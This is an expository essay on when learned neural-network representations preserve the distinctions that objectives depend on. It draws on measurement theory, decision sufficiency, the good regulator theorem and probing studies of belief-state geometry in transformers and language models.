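# What it would mean for learned representations to faithfully preserve value-relevant relations

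## How measurement theory defines a faithful representation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings tuned on data. When a trained network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, it computes lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, which form a learned representation of that input. If the input describes an outcome, a way things could turn out, people may want to rank or score the outcome from its representation alone. Any such ranking or scoring is an objective. Economists' utility functions and the reward functions used to train AI agents are both examples. People can state an objective in terms of a representation only if the representation preserves the differences between outcomes that the objective depends on. If a network assigns the same activations to a repaired bridge and to a cracked one under fresh paint, no safety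 objective stated in those activations can rank the repaired one higher.

Measurement theory, the study of when relations among numbers can express relations among things, has a precise standard for "kept". Patrick Suppes, a philosopher of science, gave the theory its modern form from the 1950s onwards, together with several mathematical psychologists. They wanted to know whether psychology could measure anything at all, and their work did not address neural networks. Answering the question of what a learned representation must keep for the sake of values therefore requires combining measurement theory with decision theory and machine-learning research on reading and altering activations.

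### Maps that keep relations

Take a pile of stones and an equal-arm balance. Put a stone in each pan, and the tilt of the arm settles which is the heavier, or whether they weigh the same. The stones, together with the relation "at least as heavy as", form a relational structure: a set of things plus the relations that hold among them. The numbers with the relation "greater than or equal to" form another. Weighing assigns each stone *a* a number *f(a)* in such a way that

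*a* is at least as heavy as *b* if and only if *f(a)* ≥ *f(b)*.

A map that meets this condition preserves structure. Mathematicians call it a homomorphism, or a strong homomorphism to stress that the condition holds in both directions.

The condition has to hold in both directions. Suppose someone gives every stone the number 5. Whenever one stone is at least as heavy as another, its number is greater than or equal to the other's, since 5 ≥ 5, so the condition holds from left to right. But it fails from right to left, because 5 ≥ 5 also holds when *a* is a pebble and *b* a boulder, so the numbers are useless for comparing weights. Suppes notes in *Representation Theory and the Analysis of Structure* (1988) that algebraists generally make do with the one-way condition, but measurement needs the two-way one.

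Two stones may still share a number if they balance. More generally, if *f(a)* = *f(b)*, then *a* and *b* must stand in the same relations to every other stone, because otherwise some relation would both hold and fail for the same number. A structure-preserving map can therefore give two things the same number only when none of the listed relations distinguishes them. The choice of relations matters a great deal, because a map that preserves weight perfectly can still give the same number to a diamond and a piece of gravel of equal weight.

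### What a ranking fixes, and what it leaves open

Outcomes can take the place of the stones, and one person's "at least as good as" can take the place of "at least as heavy as". Suppose the person's preferences are complete (for any two outcomes, the person ranks at least one as high as the other) and transitive (if *A* is at least as good as *B*, and *B* as *C*, then *A* is at least as good as *C*). Suppes proves that every finite set ranked in this way has a structure-preserving map into the numbers. This is a representation theorem, a proof that numbers or vectors can represent things whose relations meet stated conditions. To prove it, we group outcomes that tie with one another, order the groups from worst to best, number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give each outcome its group's number.

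Both conditions are necessary because any two numbers can be compared and their order never forms a cycle. Preferences that form cycles, as some people's do, therefore have no such map. The restriction to finite sets also matters. For example, outcomes might vary continuously in safety and in profit, and a person might always prefer the safer one and use profit only to break ties. If a single score represented these preferences, a low-profit and a high-profit outcome at each safety level would need different scores, with an interval between them, and the intervals for different safety levels could not overlap. But there are uncountably many safety levels, and only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line, because each contains a fraction that no other does and the fractions are countable. So no single score can represent these preferences. Two numbers per outcome can,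 if the rule is to compare the first and use the second only to break ties, so what a representation can express depends on the rule for reading it as well as on its contents.

The order in which items are presented can change the gaps between their numbers without changing their ranking. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, describes a way to number items one at a time. The first item gets any positive number. The second gets that number plus 0.5 if the person prefers it to the first, and half that number if not. Later items are numbered the same way, except that one falling between two others gets their average. If the first number is 1 and three outcomes are presented from worst to best, they get 1, 1.5 and 2. If the same three are presented from best to worst, the worst gets 0.25, the middle one 0.5 and the best 1. The person's ranking is the same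 in both cases, but the two gaps are equal in the first numbering, and in the second the upper gap is twice the lower.

A uniqueness theorem states which changes to a representation leave it equally good. For a finite ranking, these are exactly the changes that preserve order. Three ranked outcomes can be scored 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100, and both sets of scores represent the ranking perfectly. "The second gap is larger than the first" is false of the first set and true of the second, so it describes the choice of numbers and not the preferences. Under Suppes's general test, a statement that uses measured numbers has empirical meaning only if no permitted change of the numbers alters whether it is true. He applies the test to a psychologist who divides scores on a merely ordinal test by the subjects' ages. A seven-year-old with a score of 3 comes out below a twelve-year-old with a score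 of 7. Changing the 3 to a 6 keeps the order of the scores but puts the seven-year-old above the twelve-year-old.

The set of permitted changes defines the scale type. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale allows a change of zero and unit, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so gaps can be compared meaningfully but ratios cannot. For example, 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 30, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 140 and 86. A ratio scale allows only a change of unit. Length is the standard example, because rods can be laid end to end and their measurements must add up to the combined length. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom, in the dissertation that became his book *Measuring the Mind* (2005), uses two people laid head to feet. At 1.75 and 1.85 metres, they measure 3.60 metres together, and the sum works equally well in centimetres.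 If 100 centimetres is added to every measurement, the sum no longer holds, because the separate figures add up to 560 while the combined pair measures 460.

### Lotteries and trade-offs

An ordinal scale is too weak for most of what people do with objectives. Averaging scores, whether over the possible results of an action or over a training run, depends on the size of the gaps between them. With the scores 1, 2 and 3, an even chance of the best or the worst outcome averages 2, the same as the score of the middle outcome. With 1, 2 and 100, it averages 50.5. Both sets of scores give the same ranking, so the ranking alone provides no reason to prefer either average.

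John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, supplied the missing information in the 1940s by asking for preferences over lotteries as well as over outcomes. A lottery gives each of several outcomes with a known probability. Their conditions, in a common modern form, are these:

- Preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive.
- If someone prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, then some lottery between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B* (continuity).
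- If someone prefers one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was (independence).

Under these conditions there is a function *u* on outcomes, the person's utility function, such that the person prefers one lottery to another if and only if the first has higher expected utility (the average of *u*, weighted by probability). Any other function that represents the person's preferences in this way equals *αu* + *β*, with *α* positive. It differs from *u* only in its unit and zero point, so utility in this sense lies on an interval scale.

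The two sets of scores now describe different people. Someone with utilities 1, 2 and 3 finds the middle outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-two chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. For someone with utilities 1, 2 and 100, the chance of the best outcome only has to be one in 99 for the gamble to be as good as the middle outcome. Saying that the second gap is larger is now a claim about which gambles a person would take, which their choices could show to be false.

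R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed in 1964 that trade-offs between two factors can establish intervals, as gambles can. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, treats two steps on one factor as equal if the same step on the other factor cancels each of them. It requires the value of each combination to be a sum of one term per factor, possibly after rescaling the values in a way that preserves their order. This is impossible if the effect of one factor reverses direction depending on the level of the other. In Borsboom's example, the factors are the intensity and frequency of a tone. If greater intensity made low tones sound louder and high tones sound softer, no additive scale of loudness could exist.

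### Activations in place of numbers

Nothing in the two-way condition requires the images to be numbers. Green, Morgan and Cheong (2020), in *Observement as Universal Measurement*, state the same condition with strings of symbols or graphs as the images, and count DNA sequences and coded records of animal behaviour as cases of it. Vectors of activations fit just as well. One thing is missing, though. Numbers come with an agreed relation, "greater than", and a list of four thousand activations does not. Someone has to choose a readout: a function from the representation to a score or a choice. Write *h(x)* for the activations that a network assigns to outcome *x*, and *r* for the readout. The condition for a preference then becomes

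*x* is preferred to *y* if and only if *r(h(x))* > *r(h(y))*.

The readout class is the set of allowed readouts. It might contain only weighted sums of the activations (linear readouts), or small neural networks, or all functions. An objective is expressible in a representation if some allowed readout reproduces it. The objective's scale type determines what the readout must preserve. A ranking requires only the order, while a utility function also requires the gaps between values.

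In practice, researchers look for readouts using probes, which are small readouts trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The researcher collects inputs for which the quantity is known, records the activations, fits the probe to them without changing the network, and tests it on held-out inputs. Success shows that a readout of that class can recover the quantity, but it is not evidence that the network uses the quantity in its later computation. To test that, researchers use interventions such as steering, in which they add a vector to the activations and observe how the network's behaviour changes.

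A relation among outcomes is value-relevant, for a stated family of objectives, if at least one objective in the family depends on it. The simplest such relation is a difference between two outcomes, which is value-relevant if some objective in the family scores them differently. A representation is faithful, for a stated set of outcomes and a stated readout class, if it preserves a stated set of relations.

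"Faithful" has no definite meaning unless all three are specified. For example, a house might have four possible outcomes: the heating is high or low, and the season is winter or summer. One objective is to save fuel. Another is comfort, which favours high heating in winter and low heating in summer. If a network's representation contains only the heating level, it is faithful for fuel but not for comfort, because high heating gets the same activation in winter and summer, and no readout can score the two differently. Faithfulness therefore depends on which relations the representation has to preserve. It also depends on which outcomes are included. With only the winter outcomes, the same representation is faithful for both objectives, since comfort in winter rises with the heating. A test run only on winter data would never reveal that the representation fails for comfort once summer is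 included.

In the last case, the representation contains heating and season as two separate numbers. All four outcomes now have different representations, but no linear readout gives comfort, because the weight on heating would have to be positive in winter and negative in summer. A readout that can multiply the two numbers does give comfort. If any readout is allowed, a representation is faithful to every objective as long as it assigns different activations to any two outcomes that some objective separates, because the readout can be a lookup table. A claim of faithfulness is therefore stronger when the class of allowed readouts is narrower.

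Philosophers of mind met a version of this difficulty when they borrowed the homomorphism from measurement theory to explain how brains represent the world. Plebe and De La Cruz (2018), in *Neural Representations Beyond “Plus X”*, recount that the definition admitted systems that nobody would call representations, and that its defenders kept proposing "homomorphism plus X", with a different X each time. They trace part of the trouble to the target of the map. Measurement theory maps onto numbers, which theorists can prove things about, while philosophers of mind map onto "the mind", which may be vaguer than whatever it represents. This is less of a problem for artificial networks, because anyone with access to the model can record every activation exactly. A limit on readouts is a natural candidate for the X in these networks, though researchers still have to justify the limit they choose.

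### Differences among outcomes, or somebody's preferences

A network might preserve the differences on which objectives depend, or it might preserve someone's preferences, and the two are easy to confuse. In the house example, the representation with both heating and season preserves the differences but contains nobody's preference. A miser and an invalid could each state their objective in terms of it, and nothing in the activations favours one objective over the other.

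A network could instead preserve a particular ordering. For example, a single activation might rise exactly as the miser's satisfaction does. A trivial readout would recover the miser's ranking from it, but the invalid could not use it because it does not distinguish winter from summer. Preserving one person's ordering settles the objective, which preserving the differences leaves open, and may discard every difference to which that person is indifferent.

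To support a claim about differences, a researcher has to show that the representation can express many objectives, ideally including some that nobody had in mind during training. A claim about an ordering requires evidence of actual choices, and the researcher has to specify whether those choices are one user's, the average rater's, or the network's own. A probe that predicts which of two outcomes people prefer is evidence for a claim about an ordering but little evidence for a claim about differences.

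### Is a structure-preserving map enough?

Some philosophers and psychologists reject the idea that measurement consists in preserving relations. In Borsboom's counterexample, people answer four yes-or-no questions: whether they have parents, have no beard, menstruate, and have given birth. Counting the yeses puts nearly everybody on a scale from 1 to 4, and the pattern of answers meets the formal requirements for an ordinal scale. But the scale measures nothing, because the questions just pick out smaller and smaller groups of people. A probe could recover an equally clean order from a network's activations, and that order might also measure nothing.

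The psychologist Joel Michell has the most developed alternative. *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004) defends a realist view on which measuring means estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit of the same attribute, which exists independently of the measuring. On this view, numbers are discovered rather than assigned, and whether an attribute is quantitative is a demanding empirical question. In 1901 the mathematician Otto Hölder set out seven conditions for an attribute of the kind physicists measure, including that any two magnitudes have a sum and that there is no smallest magnitude. Michell sees no reason to assume in advance that a given attribute meets them. A person's preferences, for example, may form only a ranking, in which case the intervals in a fitted utility function come from the fitting rather than from the preferences.

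Measurement theory must also deal with error. On a strict reading, a single violation of transitivity refutes a representation, and real data always contain violations. Borsboom concludes that either measurement is impossible or a perfect structure-preserving map is unnecessary, and he considers three repairs. The first makes the theory probabilistic by replacing observed comparisons with comparisons of expected values, so that a person may usually, though not always, pick the better option. This works mathematically and leads to models that psychometricians already use. But nobody can observe an expected value, so the theory loses its original appeal, which was to build scales from plain observations. The second assumes that true relations lie behind the noisy ones. This is harmless for length, but for preferences it means telling people that they are objectively wrong about what they prefer.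 The third looks for the numbers that come closest to the data, but Borsboom points out that the result is then no longer a homomorphism.

The two critics disagree about the objection from error. In *The Measure of Psychometrics*, a review of Borsboom's book, Michell (2008) calls it a misunderstanding. On his reading, the numbers represent an ideal structure that may lie behind the data, much as Galileo's and Newton's laws describe idealised motions, so nobody should expect raw data to fit it exactly.

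Rizza defends the theory against three other critics, arguing that some of their criticism mistakes one kind of result for the whole subject. Measurement theorists also work with codings that are not single structure-preserving maps, such as expected utility, and they study whether a finite set of observed comparisons is compatible with a model, which comes down to solving a system of inequalities. They can also start from numerical data. In one model, the data are the numbers that people assign to sounds, and the theorist works back from these to an underlying relation among the sounds. A researcher who starts from activations is in a similar position. Rizza also cites cases where experiments contradicted a simple assumption. Listeners asked to produce a sound midway between two others give a louder answer for one order of presentation than for the other, so "midway" cannot be a symmetrical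 operation. Rizza grants, however, that calibration and error are not an integral part of the mathematical theory. Rizza's defense is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theory is too rigid to be useful, but it does not resolve Michell's question about real quantities.

How much the realist objection matters depends on the claim. When a researcher writes down an objective and asks whether a representation can express it, the objective is a known function, so there is no hidden attribute. But the objection applies in full to the claim that a network's activations measure the strength of people's preferences between outcomes, or of the network's own, and evidence about the order of those preferences is not enough to support a claim about their strength.

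Error matters in both cases. A probe that orders 95 per cent of pairs correctly is a closest fit, the last of Borsboom's repairs, and not strictly a structure-preserving map. Whether it is good enough depends on how the errors are distributed. Errors scattered evenly may be noise. But if they all involve one distinction that the network does not represent, an objective that depends on that distinction cannot be expressed, and the high average accuracy hides this failure.

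## What a summary must keep when the objective is not yet known

People often build a representation before anyone has settled the objective. A hospital writes up a case before deciding which results to reward, and a company trains a network before users bring it their tasks. Whoever makes the summary has to choose what to leave out without knowing what others will need from it. In a world small enough to list in full, we can work out exactly what the summary must keep.

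### One patient and four outcomes

Suppose a patient either recovers or does not, and the doctor either tells the patient the truth about the illness or does not. An objective assigns a score to each of these four outcomes, so in this example it is a list of four numbers.

Suppose first that a readout can be any lookup table from activations to scores. An objective is then expressible exactly when it gives equal scores to any two outcomes with the same activations. For example, a representation that contains only whether the patient recovered can express "1 if recovered, else 0", but it cannot express any objective that depends on honesty.

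For a family of objectives, the representation must separate any two outcomes that at least one objective scores differently. Suppose the family contains two objectives, "1 if recovered, else 0" and "1 if told the truth, else 0". Together they distinguish all four combinations of recovery and truth-telling, so a faithful representation must keep the four outcomes separate. It can then express any objective on these outcomes, including all sixteen that score them with zeros and ones, even though only two were listed. Ten yes-or-no objectives can separate up to 1,024 outcomes. The representation may still lose differences that no listed objective depends on, such as whether the patient was in pain.

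Limiting the readouts changes this. Suppose the representation contains two numbers, *recovered* and *told*, each 1 or 0, and only linear readouts of the form *c* + *a* × *recovered* + *b* × *told* are allowed. Suppose also that the objective is 1 if both numbers are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Outcome | Linear readout | Objective | Closest linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered and told | *c* + *a* + *b* | 1 | 0.75 |
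| Recovered, not told | *c* + *a* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Told, not recovered | *c* + *b* | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | *c* | 0 | −0.25 |

In every linear readout, the scores for "recovered and told" and "neither" add up to the same total as the other two scores, 2*c* + *a* + *b*. Lists of four scores form a four-dimensional space, and the lists that satisfy this equation fill only three of its dimensions. The objective does not satisfy it, because its first pair of scores adds up to 1 and its second pair to 0. The closest linear fit is off by 0.25 on every outcome and explains two-thirds of the variance in the scores (an R² of 0.67). The representation contains both facts perfectly, so the unexplained third is not noise, though someone who found this R² with a probe might think it was. More data would not improve the fit, but adding a third number equal to *recovered* × *told* to the representation would.

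The linear readout is good enough if only the top rank matters. Someone choosing from any menu of these outcomes can take the one with the highest *recovered* + *told*. If the menu includes "recovered and told", this rule picks it. If not, every outcome on the menu scores 0 under the objective, so any choice is equally good. For comfort in the heated house, a linear readout can't even identify the best option, because no single weight on heating picks the right setting in both seasons.

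That concession no longer holds when a plan's outcome is uncertain. Suppose one plan of care is equally likely to lead to "recovered and told" or "neither", and another is equally likely to lead to "recovered but not told" or "told but not recovered". The objective gives the plans expected scores of 0.5 and 0, but every linear readout of *recovered* and *told* gives them the same average, so it cannot be used to identify the better plan.

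The example also shows that a summary needs more information when outcomes are uncertain. Under both plans, the chance of recovery is one half, and so is the chance of hearing the truth. A summary with only those two probabilities is enough to score plans on recovery, honesty or any weighted sum of the two, but it can't distinguish the two plans. To score them on "recovered and told" as well, it must include the probability of both, and those three numbers determine the probabilities of all four outcomes. If the representation contains all four probabilities, a linear readout can compute the expected score for any objective, because an expected score is always linear in the probabilities.

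### What a known loss requires

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) works out how much a representation must keep for a single objective, when that objective is a loss, meaning one that penalises errors. A representation is Bayes-sufficient for a given loss and data distribution if some readout of it always takes an action with the lowest expected loss given the input.

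Suppose one case record implies a 55 per cent chance of recovery and another implies 95 per cent. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best answer for both records is "will recover", so merging them does not increase the loss. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so the best reports are 0.55 and 0.95. If the two records are equally common and the representation merges them, the best possible report for both is 0.75, and the average loss rises from 0.443 to 0.562.

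When the best action is always unique, a representation is Bayes-sufficient exactly when it separates all inputs whose best actions differ. This is the patient criterion again, with best actions in place of scores. Each loss has its own best action and so its own minimum content:

| Loss | What the representation must keep |
|---|---|
| Zero-one loss | The most probable class |
| Squared loss | The mean of the predicted quantity |
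| Brier loss (the squared error of a probability), two classes | The probability of one class |
| Log loss, finitely many classes | The probability of every class |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule (a loss that only the true probabilities minimise) | The whole predictive distribution |

A representation is sufficient if it keeps the required content, and minimal if it also keeps nothing else. Sevetlidis illustrates this with an artificial world in which a sign determines which of two classes is more probable, a level from one to five determines how probable it is, and a label with seven values has no effect. The sign alone is sufficient and minimal for zero-one loss. Under log loss, it does worse than sign and level together (0.562 against 0.504). Adding the label to sign and level doesn't change the attainable loss, but a readout fitted to 10,000 examples did slightly worse with it because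 it had to estimate seventy cases instead of ten.

A loss determines the minimum that an optimal network must keep, but not how much more a trained network will keep. Sevetlidis also took an image network pretrained on general photographs and retrained it to name which of 40 biological families an organism belongs to. A linear probe on the retrained network could then identify which of 277 species a picture showed 43 per cent of the time when the representation had 512 numbers, and 32 per cent when it had 64. Retraining on species instead gave 54 per cent. The same probe reached 46 per cent before any retraining, so the species information did not come from the family training. Training for the coarse objective removed fine distinctions that the network already had, and removed more of them when the representation was smaller. Someone who later wants an objective that depends on species is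 therefore relying on the representation having had spare capacity to keep those distinctions.

### Merging more than two cases

Inputs that share a summary must have at least one best action in common, but their other best actions can differ. For example, if *a* and *b* tie for best for one input and only *a* is best for another, the readout can choose *a* for both.

Checking that merged inputs share a best action is harder than checking that merged outcomes have equal scores. Equal scores can be checked two outcomes at a time, because if *A* scores the same as *B*, and *B* the same as *C*, then *A* scores the same as *C*. Sharing a best action is not transitive, and checking every pair is not enough either. If three inputs have the sets of best actions {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}, any two can be merged, but all three cannot, because no action is best for all of them.

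*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which a controller decides whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or decline. Asking and assisting are equally good for one request, asking and declining for another, and declining and assisting for a third. Each pair of requests therefore shares a best action, but all three do not. If the controller receives the same input for all three, its probability of choosing wrongly is at least one third for at least one of them, even if it chooses at random. The paper also proves that, with *m* actions available, any group of inputs with no shared best action contains a group of at most *m* inputs that also has none. With three actions, it is therefore enough to check pairs and triples, and if every input has a unique best action, pairs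 are enough. Nobody knows how common conflicts that pairwise checks would miss are in real systems. The paper demonstrates one in a constructed benchmark, but a candidate found by searching natural-language requests did not hold up in fresh tests.

Their method for splitting up a controller's excess loss can be used more widely. It separates the loss due to information missing from the input, limits on the allowed readouts, and imperfect fitting. In one test, the controller received sixteen on/off features of the activations of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and its readouts had to be linear with a constant. On a loss scale from 0 to 1, missing information added 0.060, the limits on readouts 0.047, and imperfect fitting 0.022. Allowing products of two features reduced the 0.047 to 0.007, and allowing products of three removed it, so part of this controller's problem was the same as with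 "recovered and told". Removing the 0.060 would require a richer input.

### Repairing the good regulator theorem

So far the objective has been fixed in advance. The best-known attempt to derive what a system must represent from its good performance alone is a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. They stated it in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*.

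Conant and Ashby's regulator observes the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together produce a result. A good regulator makes the result as predictable as possible by minimising the result's entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. If the regulator's responses in some state lead sometimes to one result and sometimes to another, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single result in each state, and any random choice among responses that give that result is unnecessary. Without that randomness, its response is a function of the state, which is all Conant and Ashby mean by a model.

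John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is a rather silly notion of a model, because a regulator that copies the state to its output would count as having a model. He repairs the theorem in three steps.

1. The regulator receives observations from which the state can be worked out, instead of the state itself. The old proof still applies, and the response now depends on the observations only through the state.
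2. The observations may leave the state uncertain, and the goal becomes the highest expected utility. Two observations that lead to the same posterior distribution (the probabilities of the states given the observation) pose exactly the same problem. A regulator without needless variation responds to them in the same way, so its response is a function of the posterior.
3. The regulator makes a summary of its first observation and loses the rest. More information then arrives and settles which "game" it is playing, that is, which responses are good in which states. It has to respond using only the summary and the game.

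Step 2 shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had computed the posterior. The regulator may not contain any representation of that posterior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends this step to regulators that minimise entropy and stresses the same limit.

Step 3 constrains the inside of the regulator, because the summary is a definite internal quantity. Call a full plan, with a response for every game, a strategy, and assume that the best strategy is unique. Observations with the same posterior then have the same best strategy. Suppose also that for any two different posteriors, the best responses differ in at least one game. Different posteriors then require different strategies, and therefore different summaries. Finally, suppose that the summary contains as little information as optimal play allows. It then cannot separate two observations with the same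 posterior, since that would add information without improving any response. The summary therefore takes the same value for two observations exactly when their posteriors are equal, which makes it an encoding of the posterior.

In the hospital, the case record is the first observation and the game is whatever objective someone announces later. How much the summary must keep depends on how rich the set of possible games is. Suppose each game offers, at a set price, a bet that pays 1 if the patient recovers, so that accepting is best when the probability of recovery is above the price. If the price is always 0.5, the smallest summary is a single yes or no, which doesn't distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.95. Adding a price of 0.75 separates them. Nine prices from 0.1 to 0.9 require only that the summary place the probability in one of ten intervals. The summary has to keep the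 exact probability only if some price falls between every two probabilities that could arise. Even then, the summary need not keep the probability of "recovered and told" unless the games include bets on that combination, as well as separate bets on recovery and on honesty.

### Comparing summaries across every decision

Two decades before Conant and Ashby, the statistician David Blackwell studied the extreme case, in which the family contains every decision problem. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, treats any source of observations about an unknown state as an experiment, so a case record and a summary of it both count. One experiment is at least as informative as another if it allows equally good or better decisions whatever the available actions and losses. This holds exactly when someone could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the observations from the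 first, with no further access to the state. Sherman and Stein proved this equivalence for experiments with finitely many possible results, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

Many pairs of summaries can't be ranked under this standard. A summary that records only recovery and one that records only honesty are each better for some objectives, and neither can be reproduced from the other. But no summary is better than the full record, and the posterior is just as good, because nothing else in the record bears on the state. Blackwell's comparison and Wentworth's theorem therefore give the same requirement for a summary. Pruss (2025) describes the same ordering in terms of posteriors. Before the observation arrives, an experiment amounts to a distribution over the posteriors it might produce, and one experiment is at least as good as another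 when it gives at least as high an average for every convex function of the posterior. The functions are convex because the value of acting on a posterior is the highest expected utility among the available actions. Each action's expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex.

Requiring one summary to be at least as useful as another for every decision problem is a strong condition, and Blackwell also defined weaker comparisons limited to problems with *k* available actions. When the state has only two possible values, all these comparisons are equivalent and reduce to rates of false alarms and misses. When the state is as complicated as the outcomes people care about, the choice of decision problems can change which summary is better.

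### Where the assumptions fail

Wentworth's result depends on optimal play, a penalty for using memory and a rich set of games. Relaxing optimality slightly does limited damage if every game noticeably affects average performance. For example, a regulator that merges recovery chances of 0.74 and 0.76 loses at most 0.01 on a bet at 0.75. But a game that almost never comes up has almost no effect on the average, so a nearly optimal regulator can ignore information that only that game requires. This is a problem for values because some of the distinctions that matter most to people, such as whether a patient consented, might affect very few training tasks.

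The theorem also assumes a penalty on memory. Without one, the regulator can keep the whole record, which is sufficient for any objective, and the theorem no longer determines the form of the stored information. The richness assumption, that the tasks separate every pair of posteriors, connects the result to unknown objectives. It is also the easiest assumption to doubt, because real training tasks are not chosen to do this.

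A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers an answer without the three assumptions, though it gives up a good deal. It considers a deterministic agent coupled to an environment, and an observer who names a set of acceptable joint states. The agent is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of acceptable joint states that the coupled system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set and treat the list as the agent's belief about its surroundings. The paper proves that beliefs attributed this way always update consistently with what the agent senses, so every good regulator has a model, at least under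 some interpretation.

The model may be trivial, however. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore only one "belief", which never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. The doorstop's single state merges every outcome, so the only objectives expressible in it are those that score all outcomes equally.

### Belief states in small transformers

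Whether trained networks keep anything like a posterior is a question for experiments. Networks trained to predict sequences are a natural place to look, because log loss on the next item already requires a full set of probabilities. Predicting well over time may require the network to keep more than that, because two histories can give the same probabilities for the next item but different ones for later items. A predictor that dropped the difference would make worse predictions later. This argument is rigorous for recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state. It is weaker for transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they can access every earlier item in their input and do not have to store a summary.

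*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests transformers on data from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token, one symbol from a small alphabet, with each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only the tokens can maintain a belief state, the posterior over the hidden states. If the row vector *η* is the current belief, and the matrix *T(x)* contains the joint probability of making each move and emitting token *x*, then the new belief after seeing *x* is *ηT(x)*, rescaled to sum to 1. Because the experimenters chose the process, they could calculate the correct belief for every input.

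Their transformers had four layers, one attention head per layer (the component that draws on earlier tokens), 64 activations per position and a context of ten tokens. They were trained only to predict the next token. The researchers then fitted a linear map, with a constant, from the activations to the correct beliefs. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this fractal from the last layer. The fractal appeared gradually during training, and it remained when the researchers fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the middle of the triangle, so the fitting method does not produce the fractal by itself.

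Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Its next-token probabilities determine the beliefs exactly, so a network could represent only those probabilities and get the same result. A second experiment therefore used RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. The process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. The network kept distinctions that predicting the next token did not require. Distances between the beliefs recovered from it matched the true distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token probabilities with an R² of only 0.31.

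No single layer contained the RRXOR beliefs, though, and Shai and colleagues recovered them only by joining the activations of all the layers. That gives the regression several times as many inputs to fit with, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than for Mess3. A transformer can also solve the task without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built one that solves RRXOR perfectly this way.

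If a network represents beliefs linearly, the expected score of any objective on the hidden states is a linear readout of the belief. One representation therefore serves every such objective, including "recovered and told" in the patient example. But this covers only differences that show up in the data. Training on prediction doesn't push a network to separate two situations that lead to the same distribution over everything that follows. If no later text depends on whether the doctor told the truth, a perfect predictor can represent the honest and dishonest cases identically.

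### From toy networks to language models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks and transformers, and interprets attention as building this geometry by moving information around the space of beliefs. It was still unknown whether anything similar happens in language models, which are not trained on data from hidden Markov models.

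In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. Three-quarters of these processes were newly designed so that they were unlikely to be in the training data, and the language models had to infer each process from the sequence itself. After 15,000 letters, linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden state with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. Shuffled and random beliefs gave very low values. In three families of processes, beliefs contain more information than the next-token probabilities do. The activations predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could in two of these families, and results varied in the third. The activations also held more information than the models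 used. The main model's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a simple rule based on the last three to five letters, while a readout of its activations could do better than its output.

The same paper also tested replacing the belief in the activations with a different one at the last ten letters. The model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, especially when the change was made in the last third of the layers. Inserting an unrelated random belief did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the models use the recovered belief, but it doesn't show whether they use the part that goes beyond the next token, which matters most for objectives about later outcomes. The paper also selected processes that the models could predict well.

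The signal is weaker in ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote normal prose while being steered along one of eight directions, with the active direction moving step by step around a ring. A small transformer trained on this text encoded the correct belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped among the eight in no particular order, reached 0.41 on the ring-ordered text. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and the rest from knowing how directions follow one another. The first network also preserved the order of the directions. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order best fitted its average activations for the eight directions, whereas the true order did not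 stand out in the control networks.

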